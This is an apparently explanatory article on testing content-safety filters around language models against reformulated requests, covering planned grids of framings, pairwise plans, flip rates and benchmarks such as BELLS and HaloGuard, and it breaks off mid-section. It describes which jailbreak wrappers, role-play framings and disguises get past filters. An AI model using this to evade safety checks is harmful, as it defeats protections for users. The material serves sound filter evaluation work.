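# Measuring how well content-safety filters cover reformulations of the same request

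## Content-safety filters, reformulated requests and two meanings of coverage

A content-safety filter is a classifier that reads a text and decides whether it breaks a content policy, the written list of things a service will not help with. Companies place these filters around large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a check separate from the models' own safety training. Research papers also call them guard models or guardrails. A filter only returns a verdict, safe or unsafe, usually with a category and a number.

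Reformulations are requests that have the same aim but differ in framing, depth, format or wording. For example, someone can ask for forbidden content directly or as part of a story, and can request a rough outline or full instructions, in paragraphs or as a list. A filter that blocks the direct request but allows the same request in a story has not enforced the policy. Nobody can write down every reformulation in advance, so anyone who tests a filter has to decide which ones will represent the rest.

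### From text to verdict

Most filters compute a score first and derive the verdict from it. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the arithmetic for a filter that they built from a language model. The first word of the model's output can be "safe" or "unsafe", and the model assigns each word a raw number, here *s* and *u*. The score is the probability of "unsafe":

score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*))

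The operator then picks a threshold between 0 and 1. The verdict is unsafe if the score is at or above the threshold, and safe otherwise. A text with *u* = 1.0 and *s* = 0.5 scores about 0.62, so the same filter gives a verdict of unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and safe at 0.7.

Many filters return more than this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a filter that gives a verdict, the policy category that the text falls under and a confidence for that category, with a separate threshold for each label. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service lists an overall flag, a flag for each category of harm and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The application around the filter decides whether to refuse the request, log it, send it to a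 person or pass it to a stronger filter. OpenAI also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may have to adjust any custom thresholds. A test result therefore applies to one version of a filter at one threshold, and it may no longer hold after an upgrade.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models describes classifiers that read a written policy together with the content and reason about how the policy applies, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the classifiers.

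A filter can sit before the main model, after it, or on both sides. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, says the advantage of an input filter is that it stops a bad request early and saves the cost of running the main model. An output filter catches problems that an input filter can't detect, above all harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. But an output filter can also wrongly flag a model's refusal if the refusal discusses the harm, as OpenAI's guide notes.

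Checking the request and the reply separately loses information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads the reply in the context of the request. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement, about half the rate. Two weaknesses are few to estimate a rate from, and the two systems guarded different models, but an improvement is plausible because a coded reply is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code.

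The combined filter took about 50 percent more compute to run, so Anthropic moved to two stages. The first stage uses little compute and screens everything. Only what it flags, about a tenth of traffic in one version, goes on to a second stage that uses more. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the latest version, in which the first stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activations. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slow policy-reading model examines. Staging matters for reformulations because the second stage, however good, cannot catch a wording that the first stage misses.

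### Two errors and one threshold

To score a filter, a tester needs each text labeled with the verdict that the policy requires, regardless of the filter's output. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of unsafe texts that the filter passes as safe. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe texts that it flags as unsafe. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, notes that misses expose users to unsafe content and false alarms block legitimate use.

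Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe texts but also flags more safe ones, and raising it does the reverse. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff on a filter for phishing and spam email that used scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4. With the same scores, a higher threshold lowered the false-alarm rate from 4.0 to 0.8 percent but increased the miss rate from 6.2 to 12.5 percent.

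Operators accept that kind of loss because harmful texts are rare. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1 percent of them phishing. A filter that catches 90 percent of the phishing with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags 450 of the 500 bad emails and roughly 500 good ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The same problem arises with chatbots at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their combined filter so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the older generation. These figures include correct flags, but they serve as a proxy for false alarms because most people ask for nothing harmful.

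The threshold is only useful if the scores are spread out. In a run included in *ConformalGuard*, GPT-4o used just ten distinct values to score the emails. The cut-off that kept false alarms safely under 1 percent raised the miss rate from 11.3 to 43.6 percent, because there was no value in between to use instead. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a filter that reasons in writing before it answers put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1 percent, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A score of 0.95 also doesn't necessarily mean a 95 percent chance that the text is unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the most accurate filters in the comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence estimates than a competitor.

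Whether misses or false alarms are worse depends on the product. Artificial Analysis puts creative tools and consumer chat at the permissive end, where a few misses are tolerable, and clinical tools and child safety at the strict end. A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that flags everything catches every reformulation.

### One request in twenty-seven versions

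A person might ask a chatbot for help writing a scam message that impersonates a bank to get the recipient's money or account details. This request is unsafe under almost any policy. HaloGuard has a policy for fraud and social engineering. OpenAI's moderation service has no fraud category, so the closest fit is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts.

The same request can vary in framing, depth and format. The person can ask directly, use role-play by asking the model to speak as a character who produces such messages, or present the situation as hypothetical. They can ask for an overview of how to run the scam, a step-by-step account, or technical detail about how to make it work. They can also ask for the answer as prose, as a list, or as questions and answers.

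Framing, depth and format are axes, or planned dimensions of variation, and these values are the ones HaloGuard uses. Three values on each of the three axes give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations for the bank scam alone. Each combination is a cell, and the cells for every topic in the policy form a grid.

A reformulated text belongs in a harmful cell only if it keeps the original request's harmful aim. This is easy to misjudge at the shallow end of the depth axis, where a request for a general account of how bank impersonation works may be perfectly safe. Consumer-protection offices publish such accounts. Under the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests, a request for help with fraud or scams is a violation, but a mention of the same subject for education or prevention is not. A bank employee who wants training material on spotting fake messages will use nearly all the same words as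 a scammer, and a filter that flags the employee's request has raised a false alarm.

### A full grid and a failing corner

"Coverage" has two meanings here, and published scores tend not to distinguish them clearly. Test coverage describes the test set and is the share of cells with enough valid test cases. Detection coverage is how well the filter catches the harmful cases in each cell.

Suppose a tester decides that 20 valid cases are enough to cover a cell and writes 20 harmful versions of the bank request for each of the 27 cells, 540 in all. Test coverage is 100 percent. The filter catches 19 of 20 in every cell except the one that combines role-play, step-by-step depth and the question-and-answer format, where it catches 2 of 20. Suppose a second tester runs the same filter on a set with no role-play cases, so nine cells are empty.

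| Test set | Cells filled | Test coverage | Harmful cases caught | Average caught | Worst filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 27 of 27 | 100% | 496 of 540 | 91.9% | 10% |
| No role-play | 18 of 27 | 67% | 342 of 360 | 95.0% | 95% |

The 92 percent average for the full grid hides the failing cell, because it looks like the score of a decent filter with a few scattered misses. The average for the other set hides nine empty cells, and it is higher even though the test is poorer. A developer who compared only the averages would mistake the second result for good news.

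A filter that catches 95 percent of requests in every cell can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If misses were independent, a person who submitted one version from each of the 27 cells would have only about a one in four chance of being blocked every time (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). Real misses probably cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide. Twenty cases per cell is also a small sample. A filter that catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 14 percent in that cell, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

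Averages hide such differences in published results too. Wang and Li list scores for two settings of Qwen3Guard, a family of filters from the Qwen team: a strict one that counts controversial texts as unsafe and a loose one that counts them as safe. The scores are F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe. For the largest model, the strict setting averages 83.9 over six English test sets and the loose setting 84.3. These averages are close because large differences on individual test sets cancel out. On Aegis, the strict setting scores 91.4 and the loose one 76.0, while on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the strict setting scores 68.9 and the loose one 82.8.

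False alarms can also be concentrated in some groups of prompts. The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 23.9 percent of safe prompts on average in its multilingual test, but the rate was 16.2 percent for European and Semitic languages and 68.5 percent for Indic languages, which would make the filter close to unusable for speakers of Indic languages. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scores 0.950, threatening harassment 0.637, and the "illicit" category, which would include the bank scam, 0.747. Part of that spread may come from how common each category is in the test data, which affects this measure. All of these breakdowns are coarser than a grid, and the "illicit" score does not show whether the role-play version of the bank request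 gets through.

### When is a filter covered?

Researchers and developers define coverage in three ways. Under the first definition, a filter is covered when someone has planned a grid, filled its cells with valid cases and found that the filter passes in every cell. Under the second, it is covered when rewording a text doesn't change the verdict. Testers measure this with a flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes under rewording. Under the third, it is covered when people or programs searching for failures find no new ones.

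Each answer is incomplete. A grid contains only the variations its designers thought of. A filter can give the same verdict on every rewording and be wrong each time, and a search may find nothing because it was weak.

Most developers therefore combine the two kinds of evidence. HaloGuard's developers generate cases on a grid, pair harmful requests with safe ones on the same topic and in similar words, and run continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the filter. Anthropic trains its filters on synthetic texts generated from a written policy, then pays people to look for ways past them; Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of this testing. The dispute is over which kind of evidence should count for more when they conflict, as they do whenever a filter passes every test on its grid and a tester then finds a wording that gets through.

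## Coverage as a planned grid of framings, depths and formats

Some testers give more weight to the grid because it helps developers find the cause of a failure. When a red-teamer finds a wording that gets past a filter, the developer has only one text and must guess which others would get past for the same reason. If the failure is in a grid cell, the developer knows its topic, framing, depth and format, and can compare it with neighboring cells. Suppose a filter misses the bank scam when it is framed as role-play, explained in steps and formatted as questions and answers, but catches it when only the format changes to prose. The developer then knows that format is part of the cause and what kind of text the training data lacks.

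A grid can also expose gaps before anyone runs a filter. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, report that an existing safety dataset mentioned fentanyl once in 839 drug-related entries and dealt mostly with older drugs such as cocaine. This gap was probably unintentional, and such gaps are easy to miss without a list of substances to check the entries against. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 were only in English. Of the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, so they can repeat gaps in the older data.

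But a grid can't show what is missing within a cell. *ASTRAL* puts drugs, weapons and other banned substances into a single category, so a tester could fill every cell without writing one prompt about fentanyl.

### Origins in software testing

In 1988 Thomas Ostrand and Marc Balcer described the category-partition method, a way of planning tests for ordinary programs. The tester lists the inputs and conditions that affect a function, divides each into classes of values that should behave alike, and combines the classes into test cases, leaving out combinations that cannot occur. For a command that searches a file, the classes might be an empty, short or long search term and a missing, empty or full file. One case per combination is often enough, because a program that handles one short search term correctly will probably handle others.

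The assumption that one case can represent a whole cell is weaker for language. Two role-play versions of the same bank scam request can differ in length, tone and plot, and a filter may catch one and miss the other. Each cell in a language test therefore needs several cases.

HateCheck (2021), a test suite whose development Röttger also led, brought the approach to classifiers for hate speech. It has 29 functional tests, each for one kind of expression, so the tester gets a separate score for each kind instead of one average. Some of the tests contain safe text, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. HateCheck relies heavily on templates, as do many test sets of this sort. Röttger and colleagues counted 26 datasets whose makers combined templates, among them HolisticBias, which turned 26 sentence templates and about 600 descriptions of people into 459,800 cases. Templates make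 it easy to fill cells, but the cases in a cell then resemble each other closely, so a large number of them adds less evidence than it seems to.

SORRY-Bench (2024) tests whether chat models refuse unsafe requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that it has 450 unsafe instructions in 45 classes and 20 "linguistic mutations", or ways of rewriting an instruction. That is ten instructions per class, and 9,000 rewritten versions if every mutation is applied to every instruction. Topic and wording vary separately, so a tester can check whether a model that refuses a plain request also refuses it in slang.

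### HaloGuard's grid, level by level

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a much finer grid, which the filter's developers use mainly to plan training data. They first wrote 46 policy files, 29 on harmful subjects such as fraud or weapons and 17 on ordinary subjects such as programming or creative writing. They then divided the files into 490 categories and the categories into 2,940 subcategories. In the violence file, for example, one category is arson, and one of its subcategories is the choice and use of accelerants.

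| Level | Harmful subjects | Ordinary subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy files | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| Categories | 380 | 110 | 490 |
| Subcategories | 2,416 | 524 | 2,940 |

The file for each harmful subject contains both harmful and safe subcategories, and the total of 2,416 includes both. The safe ones are for texts that come close to the forbidden ones in topic or vocabulary. A pilot version of the violence file has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 safe ones.

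Each subcategory then gets a short record that lists words harmful and legitimate texts share, legitimate uses that a filter might mistake for the harm, and the permitted values of three axes. The developers call these axes interaction shape (framing), information depth (depth) and content form (format).

For the bank scam, the full record would produce 27 cells, numbered in this table. The nine in bold make up a smaller test plan explained below.

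| Framing and depth | Prose | List | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, overview | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| Direct, step by step | 4 | **5** | 6 |
| Direct, technical detail | 7 | 8 | **9** |
| Role-play, overview | 10 | 11 | **12** |
| Role-play, step by step | **13** | 14 | 15 |
| Role-play, technical detail | 16 | **17** | 18 |
| Hypothetical, overview | 19 | **20** | 21 |
| Hypothetical, step by step | 22 | 23 | **24** |
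| Hypothetical, technical detail | **25** | 26 | 27 |

Cell 1 is a direct request for an overview in prose. Cell 15 asks the model to play a character who gives the steps of the scam as questions and answers. The example filter caught only 2 of the 20 cases in cell 15.

The developers give the most serious harms all 27 combinations of framing, depth and format, but they may restrict a safe subcategory near a sensitive topic to direct requests and overviews. In the violence file, the safe subcategory for business idioms such as "crush the competition" has only two cells, both direct requests for an overview, one in prose and one as questions and answers. This saves work but leaves no planned cell for the same idioms in role-play, where a filter could easily raise a false alarm. The developers partly make up for this in a separate step by putting attack-style wrappers around both safe and harmful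 texts.

If all 2,940 subcategories had the full grid, there would be 79,380 cells. The shortened axes make the true number lower, but it is probably still far larger than the 10,451 texts in the test portion of the dataset. If more than 387 subcategories use the full grid, the test portion is too small to have even one text per cell. The grid therefore controls what the filter learns from, but a developer who wanted a miss rate for each cell would need a much larger test set.

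The number of axes is also unclear. *HaloGuard 1.0* defines three in its text, but the caption of its main diagram mentions "seven coverage axes". Some of the difference may come from language, character encodings and attack-style wrappers, which the developers also vary. With three values per axis, three axes give 27 cells per subcategory, while seven would give 2,187. A test set that fills all 27 cells would cover 100 percent of the smaller grid but only about 1 percent of the larger one, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without a list of the axes.

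### Testing pairs of values

Few testers can run a full grid with many axes. Software testers often use pairwise testing instead, in which every value of one axis appears with every value of every other axis in at least one case. The bank-scam grid has 27 pairs: nine of framing and depth, nine of framing and format, and nine of depth and format. Each case has one framing, one depth and one format, so it covers three pairs. A tester therefore needs at least 27 / 3 = 9 cases, and nine are enough if no pair occurs twice.

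The nine bold cells in the table meet this condition. Each framing appears once with each depth and once with each format, and each depth appears once with each format. At 20 texts per cell, the plan takes 180 texts instead of 540.

Pairwise testing covers every failure that depends on two values. If the filter missed all role-play requests for steps, whatever their format, the texts in cell 13 would reveal it. But a pairwise plan can miss a failure that depends on three values, as this one does. It includes role-play with steps (cell 13), role-play with questions and answers (cell 12), and steps with questions and answers (cell 24), but not cell 15, where all three are combined. The filter would catch 95 percent of the texts in the plan, and the developer would see nothing wrong. Of the 12 sets of nine cells that cover all the pairs, four include cell 15, so a tester who picked a set at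 random would have a one in three chance of finding the failure.

The pairwise plan assumes that most failures depend on only one or two values. This may not hold for content-safety filters, since a filter learns from examples and could be weak wherever those examples were sparse. A sensible compromise is to run the pairwise plan on every topic and the full grid on the topics where a miss would do the most damage.

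### 1,260 planned prompts for seven chat models

Ugarte and colleagues tested chat models for unsafe answers using a planned grid of 420 combinations, which crossed 14 safety categories with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each combination, 1,260 in all. The categories come from BeaverTails, a large dataset of prompts about unsafe topics. The styles, such as slang, misspellings and role-play, and the persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic and to authority, come from SORRY-Bench.

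The researchers' tool can also build a pairwise plan, but the experiment used the full grid. A pairwise plan would have needed only 84 prompts, a fifteenth as many. The two largest axes have 14 and six values, so covering every pair of those values takes at least 14 × 6 = 84 prompts. That is enough because a tester can rotate the five persuasion techniques through the same prompts.

Most of the extra prompts made comparisons along a single axis more precise. Each style appears in 210 prompts and each category in 90, which is a reasonable amount of data for comparing either, but each cell has only three prompts. If a model gave unsafe answers to 10 percent of the possible prompts in a cell, a tester using three would see no failures about 73 percent of the time.

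The seven models included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was unsafe, with some errors. For comparison, Ugarte and colleagues drew another 1,260 prompts at random from BeaverTails, 90 per category, and sent them to the same models. The most effective version of their generator produced 1,126 unsafe answers, about 13 percent of the total. On five of the seven models, at least two of the generator's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe answers as the BeaverTails sample. On the other two, the best version produced 31 percent more than the sample (Vicuna) and 22 percent more (Llama 3). Another version produced slightly fewer than the sample on Llama 3 (56 against 59).

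The generator clearly found more failures than the static dataset. Balance across topics can't explain the result, because both sets had 90 prompts per category. But it is hard to tell how much the grid contributed, because it was only one of several differences. For each category, the generator had 20 example prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, while the comparison sample was random. In two of the three versions, the generator had examples of each style and persuasion technique, and in one it could search the web for recent news.

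Ugarte and colleagues measured the effects of web search and of examples of the styles and techniques by adding them one at a time, but they never varied the grid. Adding the examples came closest to testing it. The examples raised the failures on Mistral from 267 to 368 and on GPT-3.5 from 216 to 271, but slightly lowered them on three other models. Web search raised the failures on Llama 2 from 21 to 54 but hardly changed the overall total. The researchers could have isolated the grid's effect by having the same generator write 90 prompts per category with no set style or technique.

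The axes helped locate failures. Role-play drew the most unsafe answers from four or five of the seven models, depending on the version of the generator, and technical language was also effective. Neither worked well on the two Llama models, and no persuasion technique stood out overall. A tester with a limited budget could drop the persuasion axis from the next round and use those prompts to cover more topics.

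These results are weak evidence about today's filters. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they are chat models that answer requests rather than filters that classify them. Some of the prompts also look too mild to test anything. One example in *ASTRAL*'s animal abuse category asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals. Such a prompt nominally fills a cell in the grid, but under most policies it is easy to answer safely.

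### Grids that score the filters themselves

Mariaccia and colleagues built a grid called BELLS to test filters directly. One axis is the level of harm (benign, borderline or harmful), and the other is whether the request is direct or comes inside a jailbreak, a wrapper meant to get past safety measures. The dataset has 990 direct prompts (about 30 for each combination of 11 topics and three harm levels) and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions from three families of attack. The researchers tested specialized filters alongside general language models, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

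In the paper's summary table, the headings for direct and jailbreak prompts appear to be the wrong way round. The paper also gives detection rates for direct prompts topic by topic, and their averages match the column headed "adversarial". With the two headings exchanged, some of the results are:

| System | Direct harmful caught | Jailbreak harmful caught | False alarms | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
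| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard caught four out of five harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, but almost no similar requests stated plainly. In the fraud category, where the direct version of the bank scam would belong, it caught about 1 in 30 prompts, compared with 25 for Lakera and 29 for GPT-4. Averaging the direct and jailbreak results would have given LLM Guard about 40 percent and hidden the difference.

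The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, whose makers specialize in detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks. The researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, defends the choice by arguing that a filter in real use has to handle all kinds of misuse. The argument is reasonable for anyone who plans to use only one filter, but it does not show that these filters fail at the job their makers intended.

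According to the post, the BELLS score gives 25 percent weight to detection of direct requests, 25 percent to detection of jailbreaks, and 50 percent to the absence of false alarms on direct benign prompts. For LLM Guard this gives 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.799 + 0.5 × 1.000 = 0.700. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5.

The grid includes benign requests inside a jailbreak, but the score leaves them out because the researchers considered them ambiguous. According to the post, some of the filters flagged every question that came in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These filters had learned to recognize the template and largely ignored the request, but this failure doesn't affect their ranking.

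Every system did poorly in the category "expert advice". The best result was 47 percent of the prompts that the researchers considered harmful, while GPT-4 caught 30 percent and DeepSeek V3 caught 3 percent. Such different systems may all have missed the same prompts because their standards for harm differed from the researchers', especially since the general models received no written policy.

A successor to the benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, June 2026), tested 33 systems on separate sets of direct requests and jailbreaks. On direct requests, specialized filters had caught up with general models. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9 percent of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 benign ones, and its detection rate was not significantly different from those of the best general models. This reverses the main finding from 2025, although part of the change comes from the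 new benchmark's design. *BELLS-O* tests each specialized filter on its primary use, so it no longer penalizes jailbreak detectors for missing plain harmful requests.

Waibl and colleagues also restored the cells that the 2025 score had left out, which contain benign requests in jailbreak wrappers. They count a false alarm when a filter flags one of these requests. Without these cells, Lakera's filter would have looked like the best jailbreak detector in the comparison. It caught 95.3 percent of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9 percent of the benign ones. The median false-alarm rate on the benign prompts was 50.4 percent for the specialized detectors and 14.2 percent for the general models.

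Waibl and colleagues filled only part of their grid because some attack techniques took more work to apply than others. They started from 720 direct requests, 620 of them harmful, and 13 techniques. They applied eight of the techniques to every request. The other five, including role-play and hypothetical framing, needed a language model to invent a scenario each time, so the researchers divided the 720 requests among those five techniques, about 144 each. That leaves around a dozen harmful requests per topic for role-play, too few to compare topics within that framing. The final set has 6,406 prompts.

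They also used a set of 9,069 prompts, which applies 843 combinations of wrappers and rewordings to 11 requests: ten harmful ones, each on a different topic, and one benign one. The set tests disguises thoroughly, but all of its evidence about false alarms comes from variations of a single benign request. The number of prompts in a test set is therefore a poor measure of its coverage unless the number of distinct requests is also known.

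### Differences between topics

The grids described so far vary the wording of a request in fine detail, but all but HaloGuard's use fairly broad topics. In *POLY-GUARD* (a separate project from the multilingual PolyGuard filters), Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) concentrated on topic instead. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, education and cybersecurity, and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote texts that break a given rule, along with safe texts on the same subject. The full dataset has more than 100,000 examples.

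Kang and colleagues ran 19 filters on this dataset. The table shows the percentage of unsafe texts that four of these filters caught in five areas. GDPR is the European Union's data-protection law.

| Filter | Messaging | GDPR | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3 | 60.2 | 82.8 | 36.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 3.4 | 60.6 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 90.2 | 77.1 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
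| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 54.6 | 90.0 |

All four filters did much worse on code than on cybersecurity, two topics that a broad taxonomy could easily put in one category. Llama Guard 4 caught more in messaging than Llama Guard 2, but under GDPR it detected only 3.4 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for Llama Guard 2. A developer who tested only on social-media content would have concluded that the newer version was better.

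WildGuard caught the largest share of unsafe GDPR texts of any filter in the comparison, but its F1 score there was only 66.4, which suggests that it also flagged many safe texts. Some of the low detection rates in the table may occur because the filters were never meant to enforce data-protection law. A filter that misses these violations is unsuitable for an operator who needs that law enforced, whatever the cause. The developer still needs to know the cause, because adding examples of the existing categories won't help if the filter's policy lacks the rule.

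A 2026 study of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, also found that topic mattered more than framing. If this generally holds for ordinary framings, a tester should usually divide topics more finely before adding more styles. HaloGuard's developers did this, using thousands of subcategories with at most 27 cells each. The pattern does not extend to jailbreak wrappers. In BELLS, the wrapper alone changed LLM Guard's detection rate by 80 percentage points.

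### Axes that nobody named

A grid can only test variations that someone has thought of. Missing role-play cases show up as empty cells, but if nobody thought to include language as an axis, a test set entirely in English can reach 100 percent test coverage. Requests that a user spreads over several messages can go untested in the same way. Neither version of BELLS includes them, so a filter could do well on both while missing every such request.

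People can examine, dispute and add to a list of axes, which they can't do with an unplanned collection of prompts. Waibl and colleagues, for example, say that they left out conversations with several turns, AI agents and real traffic. They also left out translations into widely used languages, because they expected these to be too easy for the filters. A reader who thinks that was a mistake can run the missing test.

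Between its two versions, BELLS expanded from three families of attack to 13 named techniques and began to count false alarms on jailbreak-style requests. One of the new techniques disguises the appearance of the text, and 17 of the 19 systems tested on it caught less than half of the cases. However, the new set of direct requests contains only clearly harmful and clearly benign prompts. It drops the borderline level, where a filter's judgment is hardest to predict.

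HaloGuard's developers added language as an axis after early tests showed that the filter missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. At first they translated only the harmful training texts. The filter then learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers now translate both harmful and safe texts. Each value of a new axis needs both harmful and safe examples, or the filter may learn to predict the label from the axis value alone.

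Each new axis also multiplies the grid. A fourth axis with three values would raise the bank scam from 27 cells to 81, though pairwise testing would need no extra cases, because nine well-chosen ones can still cover every pair of values on four such axes. Adding languages increases the number of cases much more. HaloGuard's 46 added languages would turn 27 cells into 1,242 for each subcategory, and even a pairwise plan would need at least 46 × 3 = 138 cases. The developers allow each of these languages at most eight training texts per subcategory, so outside English no subcategory with the full grid can have all its cells filled.

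People can add axes to the grid and have found real failures by doing so, but the ideas for new axes have to come from outside it. Kang and colleagues took their topics from laws and company policies, and Waibl and colleagues checked theirs against the risks listed in a European code of practice. HaloGuard's developers did not learn that language mattered until they tested the filter on translated prompts, which their grid did not yet include.

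## Coverage as a verdict that does not change under rewording

A tester who measures consistency doesn't need a list of axes. The tester rewords a text and checks whether the filter returns the same verdict. If the two texts mean the same thing, a filter that classifies texts by meaning should treat them alike, so a changed verdict shows that the filter got one of them wrong. The tester doesn't need to label either text or know which verdict is wrong.

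A consistency test, which compares a filter's verdicts across wordings of the same request, also detects a weakness that the miss rate does not show. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. The first always misses the same requests, however people word them, while the second misses a random 10 percent of wordings. Someone who tries 15 wordings of one request has a 10 percent chance of getting past the first filter and a 79 percent chance of getting past the second (1 − 0.9^15).

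### Metamorphic testing

Software testers had this idea long before language models. Metamorphic testing is a method for programs whose correct output is hard to work out. The tester writes down a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. On a map without one-way streets, for example, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program returns two different lengths, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the true length.

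In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to moderation software. Three annotators read 2,000 real messages and judged 1,476 to be toxic, including 121 that they judged to be deliberately altered to get past a filter. From these examples the researchers derived eleven relations, which cover changes to characters, words and whole sentences that should leave the text toxic. They then measured an "error finding rate", the share of altered texts that a filter no longer flagged. The rate varied greatly with the kind of alteration, ranging from 0 to 82.5 percent for Huawei's filter and reaching 83.9 percent for Google's Perspective.

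These are one-sided flip rates, because the researchers altered only texts that the filter had already flagged. A filter that flagged everything would therefore get a perfect score of zero. Huawei's filter had flagged 598 of the 1,515 abusive texts they started with, and the 917 it missed in their original wording don't affect its error finding rate.

Wang and colleagues also retrained their own filter on 300 altered texts that had fooled it. Its error finding rates fell from 12.0–81.4 percent to 0–5.9 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed (91.5 to 91.2 percent). The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so the result shows that a filter can learn alterations its developers already know about.

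Later researchers extended the method to language models in general. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from earlier research and reports 561,297 tests on three models, using 36 of those relations. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, the models violated the relations in 18 percent of tests on average. Some of these failures are false positives, in which the outputs differ but the model did nothing wrong. The 2025 paper calls this a major challenge. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a multilingual safety benchmark with seven relations.

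### Two flip rates

Researchers now usually report a flip rate, but they calculate it in at least two ways. Let *g*(*x*) be the filter's verdict on a text *x*, and suppose the tester has *N* texts. If each text has one reworded version *x′*, the per-item flip rate is:

per-item flip rate = (number of texts where *g*(*x′*) ≠ *g*(*x*)) / *N*

If each text has a set of several rewordings, the tester can instead count the texts for which any rewording changes the verdict:

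set-level flip rate = (number of texts where *g*(*a*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one rewording *a*) / *N*

The set-level rate depends heavily on the number of paraphrases in the set. Suppose each paraphrase has a 5 percent chance of changing the verdict, independently of the others. With one paraphrase per text, the set-level rate is 5 percent. With five it is about 23 percent, and with 15 it is about 54 percent (1 − 0.95^15). Paraphrases of the same text probably fail together, which would make the real increase smaller. Even so, a set-level rate means little unless the tester reports the number of paraphrases.

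The right rate depends on the purpose. The per-item rate better reflects the experience of an ordinary user, who writes a request once, while the set-level rate better reflects the risk from someone who keeps rewording a request until a version gets through.

Some published figures look like flip rates but measure something else. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite online comments and sent both versions to four commercial moderation services. For OpenAI's service, they report changes of 20 to 32 percent, depending on the dataset. Their formula subtracts the share of comments flagged after rewriting from the share flagged before, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 10 comments in 100 change from unsafe to safe and another 10 from safe to unsafe, the formula gives zero, although the per-item flip rate is 20 percent. For three of the four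 services, the changes were mainly from unsafe to safe, so little canceled out. However, GPT-3.5 sometimes replaced an insult with a milder word, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

### Six open filters and their paraphrased replies

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) is the most detailed study of paraphrasing so far. It tested six open filters: a small and a large version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Pinneri and Louizos's earlier workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, measured filters' sensitivity to paraphrasing but did not try to reduce it.

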